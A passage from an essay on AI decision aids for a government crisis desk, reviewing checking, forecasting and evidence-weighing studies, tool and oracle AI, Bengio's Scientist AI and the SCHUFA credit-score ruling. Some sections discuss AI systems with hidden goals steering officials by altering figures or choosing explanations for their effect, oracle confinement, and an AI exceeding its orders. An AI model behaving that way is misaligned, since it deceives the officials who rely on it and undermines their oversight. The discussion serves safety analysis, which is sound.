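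This is the best practical result for a checking aid in this section. Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, so they weren't simply accepting whatever the software flagged, but the alerts led them to cancers they had just passed over. The number 204 may overstate what the safety net added, because a second radiologist was also reading the images and might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Also, 61 of the 204 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always become dangerous, so finding it may lead to unnecessary treatment. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were right, because finding out takes two to three years of follow-up.

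The radiologist's first reading was not entirely independent of the AI either. The system also tagged 59% of the examinations as normal before anyone read them, so a radiologist could infer from a missing tag that the AI had not cleared the case. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, but that difference reflects both features. The study was observational, and some of its authors work for the company that sells the system.

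Eisemann and colleagues also estimated the effect of leaving unread the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and radiologists would have had 56.7% less reading. As with DeepMind's hybrid, the same data support both using a checking aid and removing people from most cases.

### What people do with an objection

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of making people decide before they see an AI's answer. They asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Each participant judged 40 pairs alone, 40 with the AI's answer on screen from the start, and 40 under a delayed design. In the delayed design, participants answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, and could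 then change their minds.

Participants were right 93.17% of the time with delayed advice. That was better than with no advice, but not significantly different from seeing the AI's answer at once. The kinds of mistake people made did change, and this change can be reconstructed from the published percentages.

Out of every 1,000 decisions in the delayed design, participants disagreed with the AI about 154 times. The AI was right in about 98 of those disagreements and wrong in about 56. Participants accepted the AI's objection in 58 of the 98 cases where it was right (59%) and in 9 of the 56 where it was wrong (16%).

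When participants saw the AI's answer from the start, they accepted about 28% of its wrong answers, a higher share than with delayed advice. But they rejected only about 6% of its right answers, compared with 41% when they saw the advice after committing to their own answer. Part of that gap arises because delayed advice appears only on pairs the person has already got wrong, which tend to be harder. Kokje and colleagues nevertheless conclude that delayed advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. As a share of all decisions, both kinds of mistake fell with delayed advice, because participants saw advice much less often.

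The delayed design also shows no objection when the person and the AI make the same mistake, which happened in about 1.9% of decisions. Counting those cases, participants ended up agreeing with a wrong AI answer in 2.8% of decisions, compared with 2.1% when they saw the AI's answer from the start.

People and the AI often find the same cases hard, so they share mistakes more often than chance would predict. Participants' first answers were wrong on about 11% of the pairs that the AI got right, but on about 26% of the pairs that it got wrong. DeepMind's unaided workers also did worse on the sentences that the AI misjudged. A capable rival would look for forgeries that deceive both people and the AI. A second check helps most when it uses evidence that the first judgement didn't, such as a separate set of logs.

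In another of the face-matching experiments, participants could ask for the AI's answer. They did so about a quarter of the time and were more inclined to follow it than when it appeared automatically, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. People seem to ask for help when they are undecided, which is also when they are least able to judge the answer.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A checking aid can be fairly accurate and still raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose that 5% of the crisis desk's draft orders contain a serious error. The aid catches 80% of the faulty drafts, and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 50 are faulty and the aid flags 40 of them. The other 950 are sound and it flags 95 of those. Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, or about 30%. In general:

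share of flags that are right = (E × C) ÷ [(E × C) + (1 − E) × A]

Here E is the share of drafts with errors, C the share of faulty drafts the aid catches, and A the share of sound drafts it flags. The result depends heavily on E. With the same aid, 89% of flags would be right if half of all drafts were faulty, but only 7% if one in a hundred were.

This helps to explain why the Kenyan alerts were usually worth following. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that about 57% of visits without AI Consult contained a treatment error, in the physicians' judgment. When the last alert about treatment was red, the physicians found a treatment error 68% of the time. But they also found treatment errors in 34% of the visits that ended on green, so a clinician could not assume that green meant the treatment was free of errors. These numbers are rough because physicians rating the same record often disagreed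 about whether it contained an error. A well-staffed crisis desk should make far fewer mistakes than the Kenyan clinicians did, and the better its staff are, the larger the share of the aid's flags that will be false.

The value of the flags then depends on how the official responds. Suppose each of the 1,000 decisions has only two possible answers. If she ignores every flag, 50 decisions are wrong. If she reverses every flagged draft, she corrects 40 errors but makes 95 sound decisions wrong. That leaves 105 wrong decisions, more than double the original number, even though the aid catches 80% of errors.

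If she instead responds like the participants in the face-matching experiment, who accepted 59% of correct objections and 16% of incorrect ones, she corrects about 24 errors and introduces about 15, which leaves roughly 41 wrong decisions instead of 50. The exact figure means little, since officials may respond differently from people who compare photographs, but the benefit of the aid comes almost entirely from her ability to tell a good objection from a bad one. An aid that gives the reason for its objection, for example "the order names substation 14, which is not in the northern section", makes that easier than a red light does.

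A low share of correct flags is acceptable if checking a flag takes little effort and a missed error is serious. In PRAIM, only about one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, but a radiologist could resolve each alert by looking at the images again. The designers had also set the safety net to trigger on only 1.5% of examinations. Penda also had to limit its alerts. In early tests, AI Consult raised red alerts over missing details of patients' medical histories, and the clinic chose a more lenient threshold because clinicians begin to ignore a tool that interrupts too often. On the crisis desk, the government rather than the supplier should set the alert threshold, as it should the red line on a risk score.

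A strategic rival could plant harmless irregularities in the logs so that the aid flags more drafts that are sound. Clinics don't have this problem, because nobody is trying to set off their alarms. If the false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 20%, only 17% of the flags would be right, and the staff would learn to dismiss them before the real attack.

### When checking is cheap and when it is not

In all these studies, the check was an AI's judgement, and a person had to decide whether to believe it. Some claims allow a better check that doesn't depend on trusting whoever made the claim.

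The clearest example is a formal proof. The author, human or AI, writes the argument in a language in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program checks every step. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced that it had put the classification of finite simple groups into this form. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents finished the work in 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments. Nobody needs to trust the agents, because the program would have rejected a false step from any source. By contrast, the desk's analysts have 40,000 lines of logs but can't test the adviser's conclusion without redoing most of its work.

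Even here, people still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted, because the program confirms only that it follows as written. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science explained in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that the result concerns a fluid under a smooth outside force. A reader interested in fluids with no outside force would have needed a different theorem, which other mathematicians proved in November. The word "verified" is correct in both cases, so people have to read the theorem statements to tell them apart.

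Digital signatures are also quick to check. A short calculation shows whether a message came from the holder of a particular key and whether anyone has altered it since. The official can confirm that a server log is the one the grid operator signed, but the signature doesn't show whether the operator's sensors were accurate or whether an intruder had stolen the key. An aid can also check claims against recorded facts instantly, for example by comparing the contractor's remote session with the maintenance schedule. The result is as reliable as the schedule, provided the intruders couldn't edit it.

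Claims about the physical world are harder to check than claims about symbols or records. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof can cover a program as a mathematical object but can't guarantee what a physical machine will do when it runs the program. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson raised related doubts about plans to make AI safe through proof. A proof about the world is a proof about a model of it, and Dickson argued that for the threats that matter most, people can't build a detailed enough model or measure the starting conditions well enough.

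Engineers might prove that the grid's control software never cuts power to both hospitals at once. The proof would assume that the map of the network is accurate and that breakers open on command. If the map is out of date or a breaker has rusted shut, the proof remains valid but a hospital may still lose power. The proof is still useful because it rules out a whole class of software errors, so engineers have fewer things to inspect. The mathematical advances of 2026 make proofs much easier to produce, but someone still has to check the map and the breakers.

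A rival's intentions are the hardest thing to check. The official wants to know whether the intrusion is a prelude to an attack, a warning or the work of an AI system that exceeded its orders. No record available to her can settle this, because the rival's leaders may not have decided yet or may be trying to mislead her. An aid can still check narrower claims, such as whether the same intruders entered other networks this week. But if it marks the claim "the rival is preparing an attack" as 70% confirmed, it presents a forecast as a check, and the official may trust it more than she would if it were labelled a forecast.

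A verification-only aid for the crisis desk would need to break the report into separate claims and show how it tested each one. It might report that two logs carry valid signatures, that the third has a 12-minute gap, and that no available record shows who ordered the intrusion. The last finding is useful because it identifies the question the official has to answer herself.

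## Aids that compute consequences

Once the official knows which parts of the report hold up, she still has to choose a response. Suppose a computing aid returns these forecasts for two of her options:

| Response | Homes without power | Risk of major escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the northern section | 400,000, for certain | 1% |
| Wait | 1 million on average | 0.2% |

The aid hasn't recommended anything, so she seems to be doing the weighing herself. But she can't redo the forecasts within the hour, and an AI system with goals of its own could steer her decision toward them by changing a single figure. Researchers have argued for years about how to build a system that answers questions and has no stake in what people do with the answers.

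### Tools and oracles

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to make advanced AI safe by giving it the right goals. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he complained that the group had ignored a simpler option, which he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the driver free to change the settings or ignore the result.

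In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely results and other high-scoring actions. If programmers can separate the calculation from the next step, they can replace "execute" with "display". Karnofsky argued that such a program might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but would have no motive to deceive anyone.

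Karnofsky's definition of a tool is broader than that of a narrow-scope aid, because it includes software that displays the best-scoring action, which is a recommendation. The adviser that recommended that the official isolate the northern section would qualify. Karnofsky was trying to prevent machines from pursuing goals, and his proposal does little for an official who approves whatever appears on the screen.

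Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that "display the result" hides a hard problem. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. Nobody can read that, so the program has to select an explanation, and its designers have to supply the standard. If the standard is how accurate the user's beliefs become, or how well things turn out, then the program is selecting explanations for their effect on the user.

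Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader's comment. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is unavoidable and close, and the patient, in despair, takes their own life. This gets rid of the disease at no cost. The program searches for the answer that best meets its criteria, and a self-fulfilling forecast scores well, even though nobody gave the program the goal of harming the patient.

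The objection applies when the calculation is too large to show in full, which is also when the official most needs help. It doesn't apply to a program that just prints the number of homes on each section of the grid, since that requires no model of the reader. Karnofsky's remedy also works only if programmers can find the scoring step and detach what comes after it. Programmers wrote that step into Google Maps, but the steps inside a large language model develop during training.

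Oracle AI is a related idea with a more pessimistic assumption, that the system may be far more intelligent than its users and may have goals. An oracle acts on the world only by answering questions. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, considers ways to confine an oracle, limit its contact with people and shape its goals. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Confinement can't solve the whole problem, because people build an oracle to act on its answers. Karnofsky thought his tools avoided this difficulty, since a program without motives doesn't need to be confined.

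### Scientist AI

The most developed recent proposal is to train a system that has no motives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced "Scientist AI", a question-answering system whose only "actions" are computing probabilities. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the work, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues in July 2026, gives a formal argument for the safety of Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor.

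The Predictor takes a statement, with any relevant context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" gets a probability of 0.05. The official could enter a statement such as "Isolating the northern section will cut power to more than 500,000 homes."

She could not enter "Isolating is the best response" and expect a meaningful probability, because the Predictor accepts only statements that are true or false descriptions of the world. Bengio and colleagues treat a sentence such as "Red is the best color" as an expression of preference. The Predictor therefore suits the narrow-scope proposal far better than tool AI does, because the user has to supply the values. But this restriction is easy to get around. "The cabinet will conclude next month that isolating was the right response"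 is a true-or-false statement about the future, and an official who saw a probability of 85% beside it would have received a recommendation.

Bengio and colleagues try to keep goals out of the Predictor in two ways, one of which is to change its training data. Language models learn by imitating human writing, which is full of people who persuade, flatter and protect themselves. The researchers would rewrite the data to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Measurements, proofs and the results of computations would count as facts, and almost everything else would become a record of who said what, where and when. If the rival's ministry denied involvement at 01:40, the data would record the denial as an event, and the Predictor would estimate whether it was true.

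The other concerns what training rewards. The builders fix the dataset in advance and adjust the Predictor only according to how well it explains that data. They may not reward, rank or select a version because of what happened after people saw its answers. For example, they may not choose between two saved versions by checking which one's forecasts came true after release. Bengio and colleagues call this restriction consequence-invariance. LawZero explains the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the team's results. He can be accurate by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. Training that rewards real-world accuracy gives a forecaster a similar incentive, which consequence-invariance is meant to remove.

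| System | What goes in | What comes out | What should keep it from pursuing goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | A question and a fixed set of data | The best-scoring action, its likely results and alternatives | The program calculates and displays, and has no motives |
| Oracle AI | A question | An answer | Confinement, limited contact with people and control over its goals |
| Scientist AI's Predictor | A true-or-false statement and its context | A probability | Data that separates claims from facts, and training that ignores the effects of answers |

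Scientist AI also includes a partial answer to Yudkowsky's point about explanations. A component called the Explainer suggests further statements that bear on the question, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each. Suppose the official asks how likely a second intrusion is tonight, and the Explainer suggests that someone stole the maintenance contractor's password. If theft is 60% likely, and a second intrusion has a 50% chance after a theft and a 5% chance otherwise, then:

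chance of a second intrusion = (0.60 × 0.50) + (0.40 × 0.05) = 32%

The official can see that the forecast depends mostly on the password, which her staff can investigate. The explanation is part of the calculation, so the system doesn't have to produce a separate account for her. Bengio and colleagues accept that a neural network might also encode beliefs that it can't express in such statements, and these could influence the forecast without appearing in the explanation.

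Their main safety result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

All possible Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, as measured by the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

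The inequality is sound, but its usefulness depends on R and C being small, and nobody has measured either. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a serious plot would require many false answers that fit together, such as underestimates of the danger of every step. They argue that C is small because nothing in training favours answers with harmful effects. Both arguments are reasonable for an elaborate plot.

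The crisis desk could also fail for a much simpler reason. If the aid reports a 1% risk of escalation from isolating the grid when the true risk is 10%, that error alone may lead to a bad decision. The safety result doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power. It also doesn't cover misuse, hostile queries, or data selected to produce a particular result. A strategic rival would try hostile queries and selected data. The result therefore bears on whether the aid has a hidden agenda, and an official would need separate evidence that its forecasts are accurate and hard to corrupt.

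That evidence doesn't exist yet. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for rewriting the training data but no finished method. In July LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and that the system will first be used to monitor other AI systems and block harmful actions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also mentions plans for agentic extensions, so even the organisation most committed to a system that only predicts expects to build systems that act.

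### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecaster with no goals can still alter events, because people respond to forecasts. Suppose the official asks how likely the rival is to attack a second target tonight. If the answer is 50% or more, she will put her country's cyber forces on alert. The rival will notice and feel threatened, and the probability of an attack will be 70%. If the answer is below 50%, she won't order the alert, and the probability will be 20%.

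The aid can truthfully answer either 20% or 70%, since each answer leads to the behaviour that makes it correct. Bengio and colleagues express this as a condition that a released forecast, q, should satisfy:

q = probability of the event, given that the system releases q

Here two values of q meet the condition, 20% and 70%. In such cases, they would have the software around the Predictor choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, and they suggest preferring the safer value, which here is probably 20%. This is sensible, and far better than a hidden preference inside a neural network. But the software would still be choosing a forecast for its effect on the official, and she might never learn that 70% would have been equally accurate.

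In other cases no forecast satisfies the condition. Suppose she asks how likely the intruders are to reach the grid's control system. If the answer is 50% or more, she will cut off all remote access, which lowers the true probability to 10%. If the answer is lower, she will leave remote access open, and the true probability will be 80%. Any number the aid gives will be wrong once she has acted on it.

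Bengio and colleagues suggest that the software could then release the forecast that comes closest to satisfying the condition. In whole percentages, that is 49%, which misses the resulting probability of 80% by 31 points. A forecast of 50% would protect the grid by lowering the true probability to 10%, but it would miss by 40 points. So a rule that minimises the error would release 49%, the official would leave remote access open, and the intruders would probably succeed.

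The official can avoid most of this by asking for a separate forecast for each option. "What is the probability if I cut off remote access, and what is it if I don't?" has a stable answer, 10% and 80%. The first question also becomes harmless in this form, because she learns that an alert would raise the risk of attack from 20% to 70%. Separate forecasts don't have to include a guess about what she will do, which is a strong reason for a computing aid to report results option by option, as in the table of blackouts and escalation risks. The rival may still react to the forecasts themselves if it can steal them, or if it runs a similar aid and can guess what the desk's will show.

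Scientist AI's safety check also depends on people's reactions. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how likely certain harms are if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. If releasing the answer raises the risk too much, the system returns "noprediction". LawZero's example is a user who asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no number.

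An official might wait if she had no forecast of the blackouts, but isolate the grid if she saw one. By the figures in the opening table, showing her the forecast would raise the risk of major escalation from 0.2% to 1%. The system measures such changes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. The log-odds would rise from about −6.2 to −4.6, an increase of 1.6. If the designers had listed major escalation as a harm and set the limit at 1, the system would withhold the forecast and she would wait, so the safety check would determine her decision without recommending anything.

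The designers needn't set the limit that low, and openly withholding something is better than giving a false number. But the government should set both the list of harms and the limit, as it should an alert threshold, because they depend on a judgement about which risks are acceptable.

### The weight inside a single score

Suppose the forecasts in the opening table are honestly reported and as accurate as possible. If the official cares only about blackouts, she should isolate the northern section, because that leaves 400,000 homes without power instead of an average of 1 million. If she cares only about escalation, she should wait.

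To combine the two, she needs to decide how bad escalation is compared with a blackout. Let V be the number of homes losing power, in millions, that she would consider as bad as one major escalation. Then:

cost of isolating = 0.4 + (0.01 × V)

cost of waiting = 1.0 + (0.002 × V)

The two options are equally bad when 0.008 × V = 0.6, which gives V = 75. Isolating is better if she considers escalation less bad than 75 million homes losing power, and waiting is better if she considers it worse.

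Suppose two suppliers sell aids with identical forecasts, but each merges the outcomes into a single score:

| Value of V chosen by the supplier | Score for isolating | Score for waiting | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million homes | 0.9 | 1.1 | Isolate |
| 100 million homes | 1.4 | 1.2 | Wait |

Both aids have calculated correctly, and neither displays the word "recommend", but they point to opposite actions because their suppliers disagree about how bad escalation is. An official who sees only "isolate 0.9, wait 1.1" cannot tell that the supplier has already decided how to weigh the government's concerns, in this case a possible war against a certain blackout.

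An aid can help an official weigh outcomes and still leave the judgment to her. It could report the two outcomes separately and add that the choice depends on whether escalation is worse than 75 million homes losing power. Many officials could answer that in seconds, and they would know what they had decided. Others might refuse to trade a risk of war against blackouts at any exchange rate, and showing the outcomes separately lets them do that too.

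The figure of 75 million is uncertain because it depends on the difference between two very small probabilities. If the escalation risk of isolating were 0.5% instead of 1%, the break-even point would rise to 200 million homes. At 2%, it would fall to about 33 million. Distinguishing a 0.5% risk from a 1% risk would require data from many hundreds of similar crises, which no government has. A range of 33 to 200 million therefore reflects the evidence better than a single figure, and it may still be enough to decide. For example, an official who considers escalation worse than 200 million homes losing power should wait, whichever estimate is right.

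The blackout forecast is much better supported, because engineers can test it against a model of the network and past outages. The escalation forecast depends on what the rival's leaders will do. If the screen shows both in the same typeface and to the same number of digits, she can't tell from it that the blackout forecast is close to a measurement and the escalation forecast is largely a guess.

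The average for waiting also hides the spread of possible outcomes. It could mean that about 1 million homes are sure to lose power, or that there is a 25% chance of 4 million losing it and a 75% chance of none losing it. A government might accept the first and do almost anything to avoid the second, especially if the larger outage would also hit every hospital in the region. A computing aid should therefore show the spread wherever it is wide.

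### How a risk score changes the person who reads it

Keeping the numbers separate leaves the weighing to the official, but seeing a number may change how she weighs. Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021). They recruited 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about either releasing defendants before trial or awarding government loans.

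A court deciding whether to release a defendant has to weigh the danger of a new crime or a missed hearing against the harm of jailing someone who may be innocent. A loan programme has to weigh the chance of default against the good that the money would do. An algorithm's risk assessment doesn't measure the harm of detention or the benefit of the loan.

Such a score is meant to change how risky a person believes a case to be, but it can also change how much weight the person gives to a given level of perceived risk when deciding. Green and Chen designed their experiment to separate these two effects, and they found the second, unintended one in both settings.

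In the pretrial setting, people who saw the risk assessment reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan setting, the assessment made people more risk-averse, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. In both settings, the change in priorities counteracted the potential benefit of more accurate predictions.

This is direct evidence that an aid can change how people weigh their values even when it reports only facts. The algorithm did not rank the options or name an action, but it still changed how people traded risk against other aims. The size of the effect may not carry over to a crisis desk, since the participants were not judges or loan officers and no real defendant went to jail. An experienced official may have firmer priorities, and she would also see forecasts of more than one outcome. But some of what she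 cares about will have no number, such as the precedent her government sets by giving way to an intrusion. Those considerations seem the most likely to lose weight when blackouts and escalation appear as precise figures.

A government could look for the effect in exercises. Officials would state how likely they think escalation is and then choose a response, some with the aid's forecast on screen and others without it. If officials who state the same risk choose differently depending on whether they saw the forecast, the display has changed their priorities. The government could also have officials write down their value of V before any crisis. A forecast could still influence them, but they could compare their decision with the value they wrote down.

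### When a court calls a number a decision

If a computed number determines the outcome of nearly every case, the person who signs may no longer be making the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar conclusion about credit scores in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023). The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the results to lenders.

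A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase errors. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its methods in general terms, but refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, lost, and appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

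The dispute turned on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court split this into three conditions and found that SCHUFA's scoring met them all:

1. There must be a decision. The regulation doesn't define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability.
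2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, and nobody disputed that.
3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases.

So when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Such decisions are unlawful unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, people must have safeguards. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, these include at least the right to have a human intervene, to state their view and to contest the result.

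The Court considered a narrower reading, in which the score is only a "preparatory act" and the lender alone makes a decision. This is the natural defence for the supplier of any computing aid, who can say that it provided a number and someone else chose what to do. The Court rejected this reading because it would leave a gap in people's protection. The company that understood the score would owe no explanation, because it had decided nothing. The lender might owe one but couldn't give it, because lenders generally don't know how a score was produced. Much the same could happen after a bad night at the crisis desk, when the supplier could point to the official's signature and the official could point to a forecast that she couldn't examine.

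Legal commentators have welcomed the result but questioned the test. Nathan Genicot, in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), points out that whether a score is a decision now seems to depend on what the buyer does with it. The same score could be a decision at a bank that rejects everyone below a fixed line, and only information at one that considers it alongside other evidence. A credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before the processing, when it may not know how its customers, who include landlords, employers and insurers as well as banks, will use the score. Genicot suggests that the EU could instead treat every credit score as a decision. He notes that US law already requires credit agencies to disclose scores, and the main factors that lowered them, however anyone later uses them.

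The criticism is fair with regard to legal certainty, because a company needs to know its duties in advance. But the Court's test has considerable merit as a way to judge who decides. One official may weigh a program's output while another simply follows it, and a description of the output won't show which is happening. Like the experiment of changing an aid's output, the test depends on how closely decisions follow the number, although the judgment gives no figure for "strongly".

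Even so, an official who believes that escalation is worse than any blackout should follow the escalation forecast nearly every time, and she would still be applying her own values. A bank that had thought carefully about how much risk to accept could say the same. The Court was concerned with protecting the applicant, not with whether lenders exercised judgement. The applicant suffers the effects of the score either way and needs someone to answer for it.

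The ruling concerns decisions about individuals and their personal data, so it does not apply to a crisis desk, and the EU's AI Act exempts military and national security uses. A government could still adopt the ruling's principle in its own rules. It would record each forecast and each decision, and review the records regularly. If the forecasts had determined almost every decision, the people who built the model and chose its assumptions would have to explain and defend that work as decision-makers, and could no longer say that they had only supplied a number.

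## Aids that surface considerations

Checking and computing both start from something the official already has, such as a claim to test or an option to cost. Neither helps much with possibilities she hasn't thought of. If she assumes the rival broke into the grid, one aid will test that claim and another will forecast the rival's reactions, but the maintenance contractor with remote access to the same substations may never come up.

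An aid that surfaces considerations should fill this gap. It might lay out the evidence on each explanation for the intrusion, warn her that the next decision deserves more thought, or just prompt her with a question. She still has to reach the conclusion herself, which takes more work than reading a recommendation.

### Evidence on the person's own ideas

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) imagines two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always announces the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you evidence for and against it. She does the same for any alternative you suggest, but never gives you an answer. In a survey at a talk, only three people out of more than 100 preferred Bluster.

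Miller argues that most AI decision aids resemble Bluster. Even an aid that explains itself usually explains only why its answer is right and the others are wrong, so it has little more to offer a user who disagrees. Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", works like Prudence. The user chooses which hypotheses to examine, and the aid returns evidence for and against each one. The user can also compare any two hypotheses.

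In Miller's example, a doctor examines a mark on a patient's skin. The aid highlights three likely diagnoses out of seven possible ones, without singling one out. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. The screen shows that the mark's colour, scarring, position on the patient's back and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then check the evidence for and against melanoma in the same way.

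The design follows research on how experts decide, which found that they tend to form a hunch quickly and then look for evidence about it. In a 2003 study by J. W. Rudolph, which Miller cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixed on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Evaluative AI would make it easier to look for that evidence.

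It still depends on someone proposing the right hypothesis. A shortlist can add explanations the official has missed. But if the contractor isn't on it, she may be worse off than before, because a shortlist looks complete.

### Adding up the evidence

A list of points for and against doesn't show how much each point should count. Statisticians measure this with the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [P(e | h) ÷ P(e | not h)]

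Here h is the hypothesis, e is a piece of evidence, and P(e | h) is the probability of seeing e if h is true. The fraction in the brackets is the likelihood ratio. The evidence supports the hypothesis if the weight is positive, counts against it if the weight is negative, and has no bearing on it if the weight is zero.

Suppose the official starts by giving a 20% chance that the rival is behind the intrusion, which is odds of 1 to 4. Her analysts find that the intruders' software shares code with a tool the rival has used before, and this is 8 times as likely if the rival is responsible. They also find that the intruders worked through the rival's main national holiday, which is half as likely if the rival is responsible. If the two findings are independent, she can multiply:

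new odds = 1/4 × 8 × 1/2 = 1

The odds are now even, so the chance is 50%. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In base 2, the logarithm of the starting odds is −2, the shared code adds 3 and the holiday subtracts 1, for a total of 0, which means even odds. An aid can draw each weight as a bar, so the official can see at a glance that the shared code matters most. If the aid shows only the bars, she can also choose the starting odds herself, but to show "50%" it has to use starting odds that someone else chose.

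The calculation is wrong if the findings aren't independent. Suppose a second agency also reports the shared code, but only because it read the first agency's analysis. If the aid counts this as new evidence, the odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89%, although nobody has learned anything. People make the same mistake when they combine evidence themselves. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher said that people reading chest X-rays with help from an AI treated its assessment as if it were all new information, although the AI had used the same images.

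The weight also depends on what "not h" includes. Suppose the shared code has an 80% chance of turning up if the rival is responsible and a 10% chance if a criminal gang is, which gives the ratio of 8. A third country might also have copied the rival's tools. If it is as likely a culprit as the gang and would also leave the code 80% of the time, the chance of finding the code if the rival is innocent rises to 45%, and the ratio falls to about 1.8. With everything else unchanged, the official's estimate drops from 50% to about 18%. Leaving out one hypothesis can therefore distort the weight of good evidence, and a country trying to frame the rival would rely on that omission.

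### Better than a recommendation, but better than nothing?

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled comparison of evaluative AI with other designs. They asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, given six facts such as the house's age and location. One group saw an AI's prediction and the weights of evidence behind it. A second group saw the same weights but not the prediction. The third saw the weights for and against each price level, with no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

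| | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability people gave and what turned out to be true, so confidence improves the score only when people are right. People with evidence on all three prices scored significantly better than either other group.

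The advantage of showing evidence instead of a prediction might disappear with a more accurate AI. Compared with people who saw a prediction, those with evidence on all three prices agreed with about 21 fewer of every hundred wrong answers, but disagreed with about 7 more of every hundred right ones. If people always responded like this, showing evidence would cause more mistakes than it prevented once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. Many aids would be more accurate than that in ordinary use. In strategic rivalry, though, the relevant figure is the aid's accuracy on the cases that the rival has tried to corrupt.

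Le and colleagues then asked another 95 people to explain their choices. Those with evidence on all three prices used it more than the other groups did, and they noticed when two prices had almost equal support. But relying on the evidence also meant they could be misled when it was wrong. For one house, all the evidence on a medium price was favourable and there was strong evidence against a high price. The correct answer was high, but everyone chose medium. A rival could try to recreate that case by planting several consistent clues.

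These experiments can't show whether evidence is better than no help, because everyone in them had some help from the AI. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) included people who worked without the AI. In that experiment, 375 participants in Germany each read 20 facts about four strangers and estimated the probability that each stranger earned more than the median income. The AI was right about 15 of the 20 strangers in the pool.

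| Help | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Recommended probability | 0.173 |
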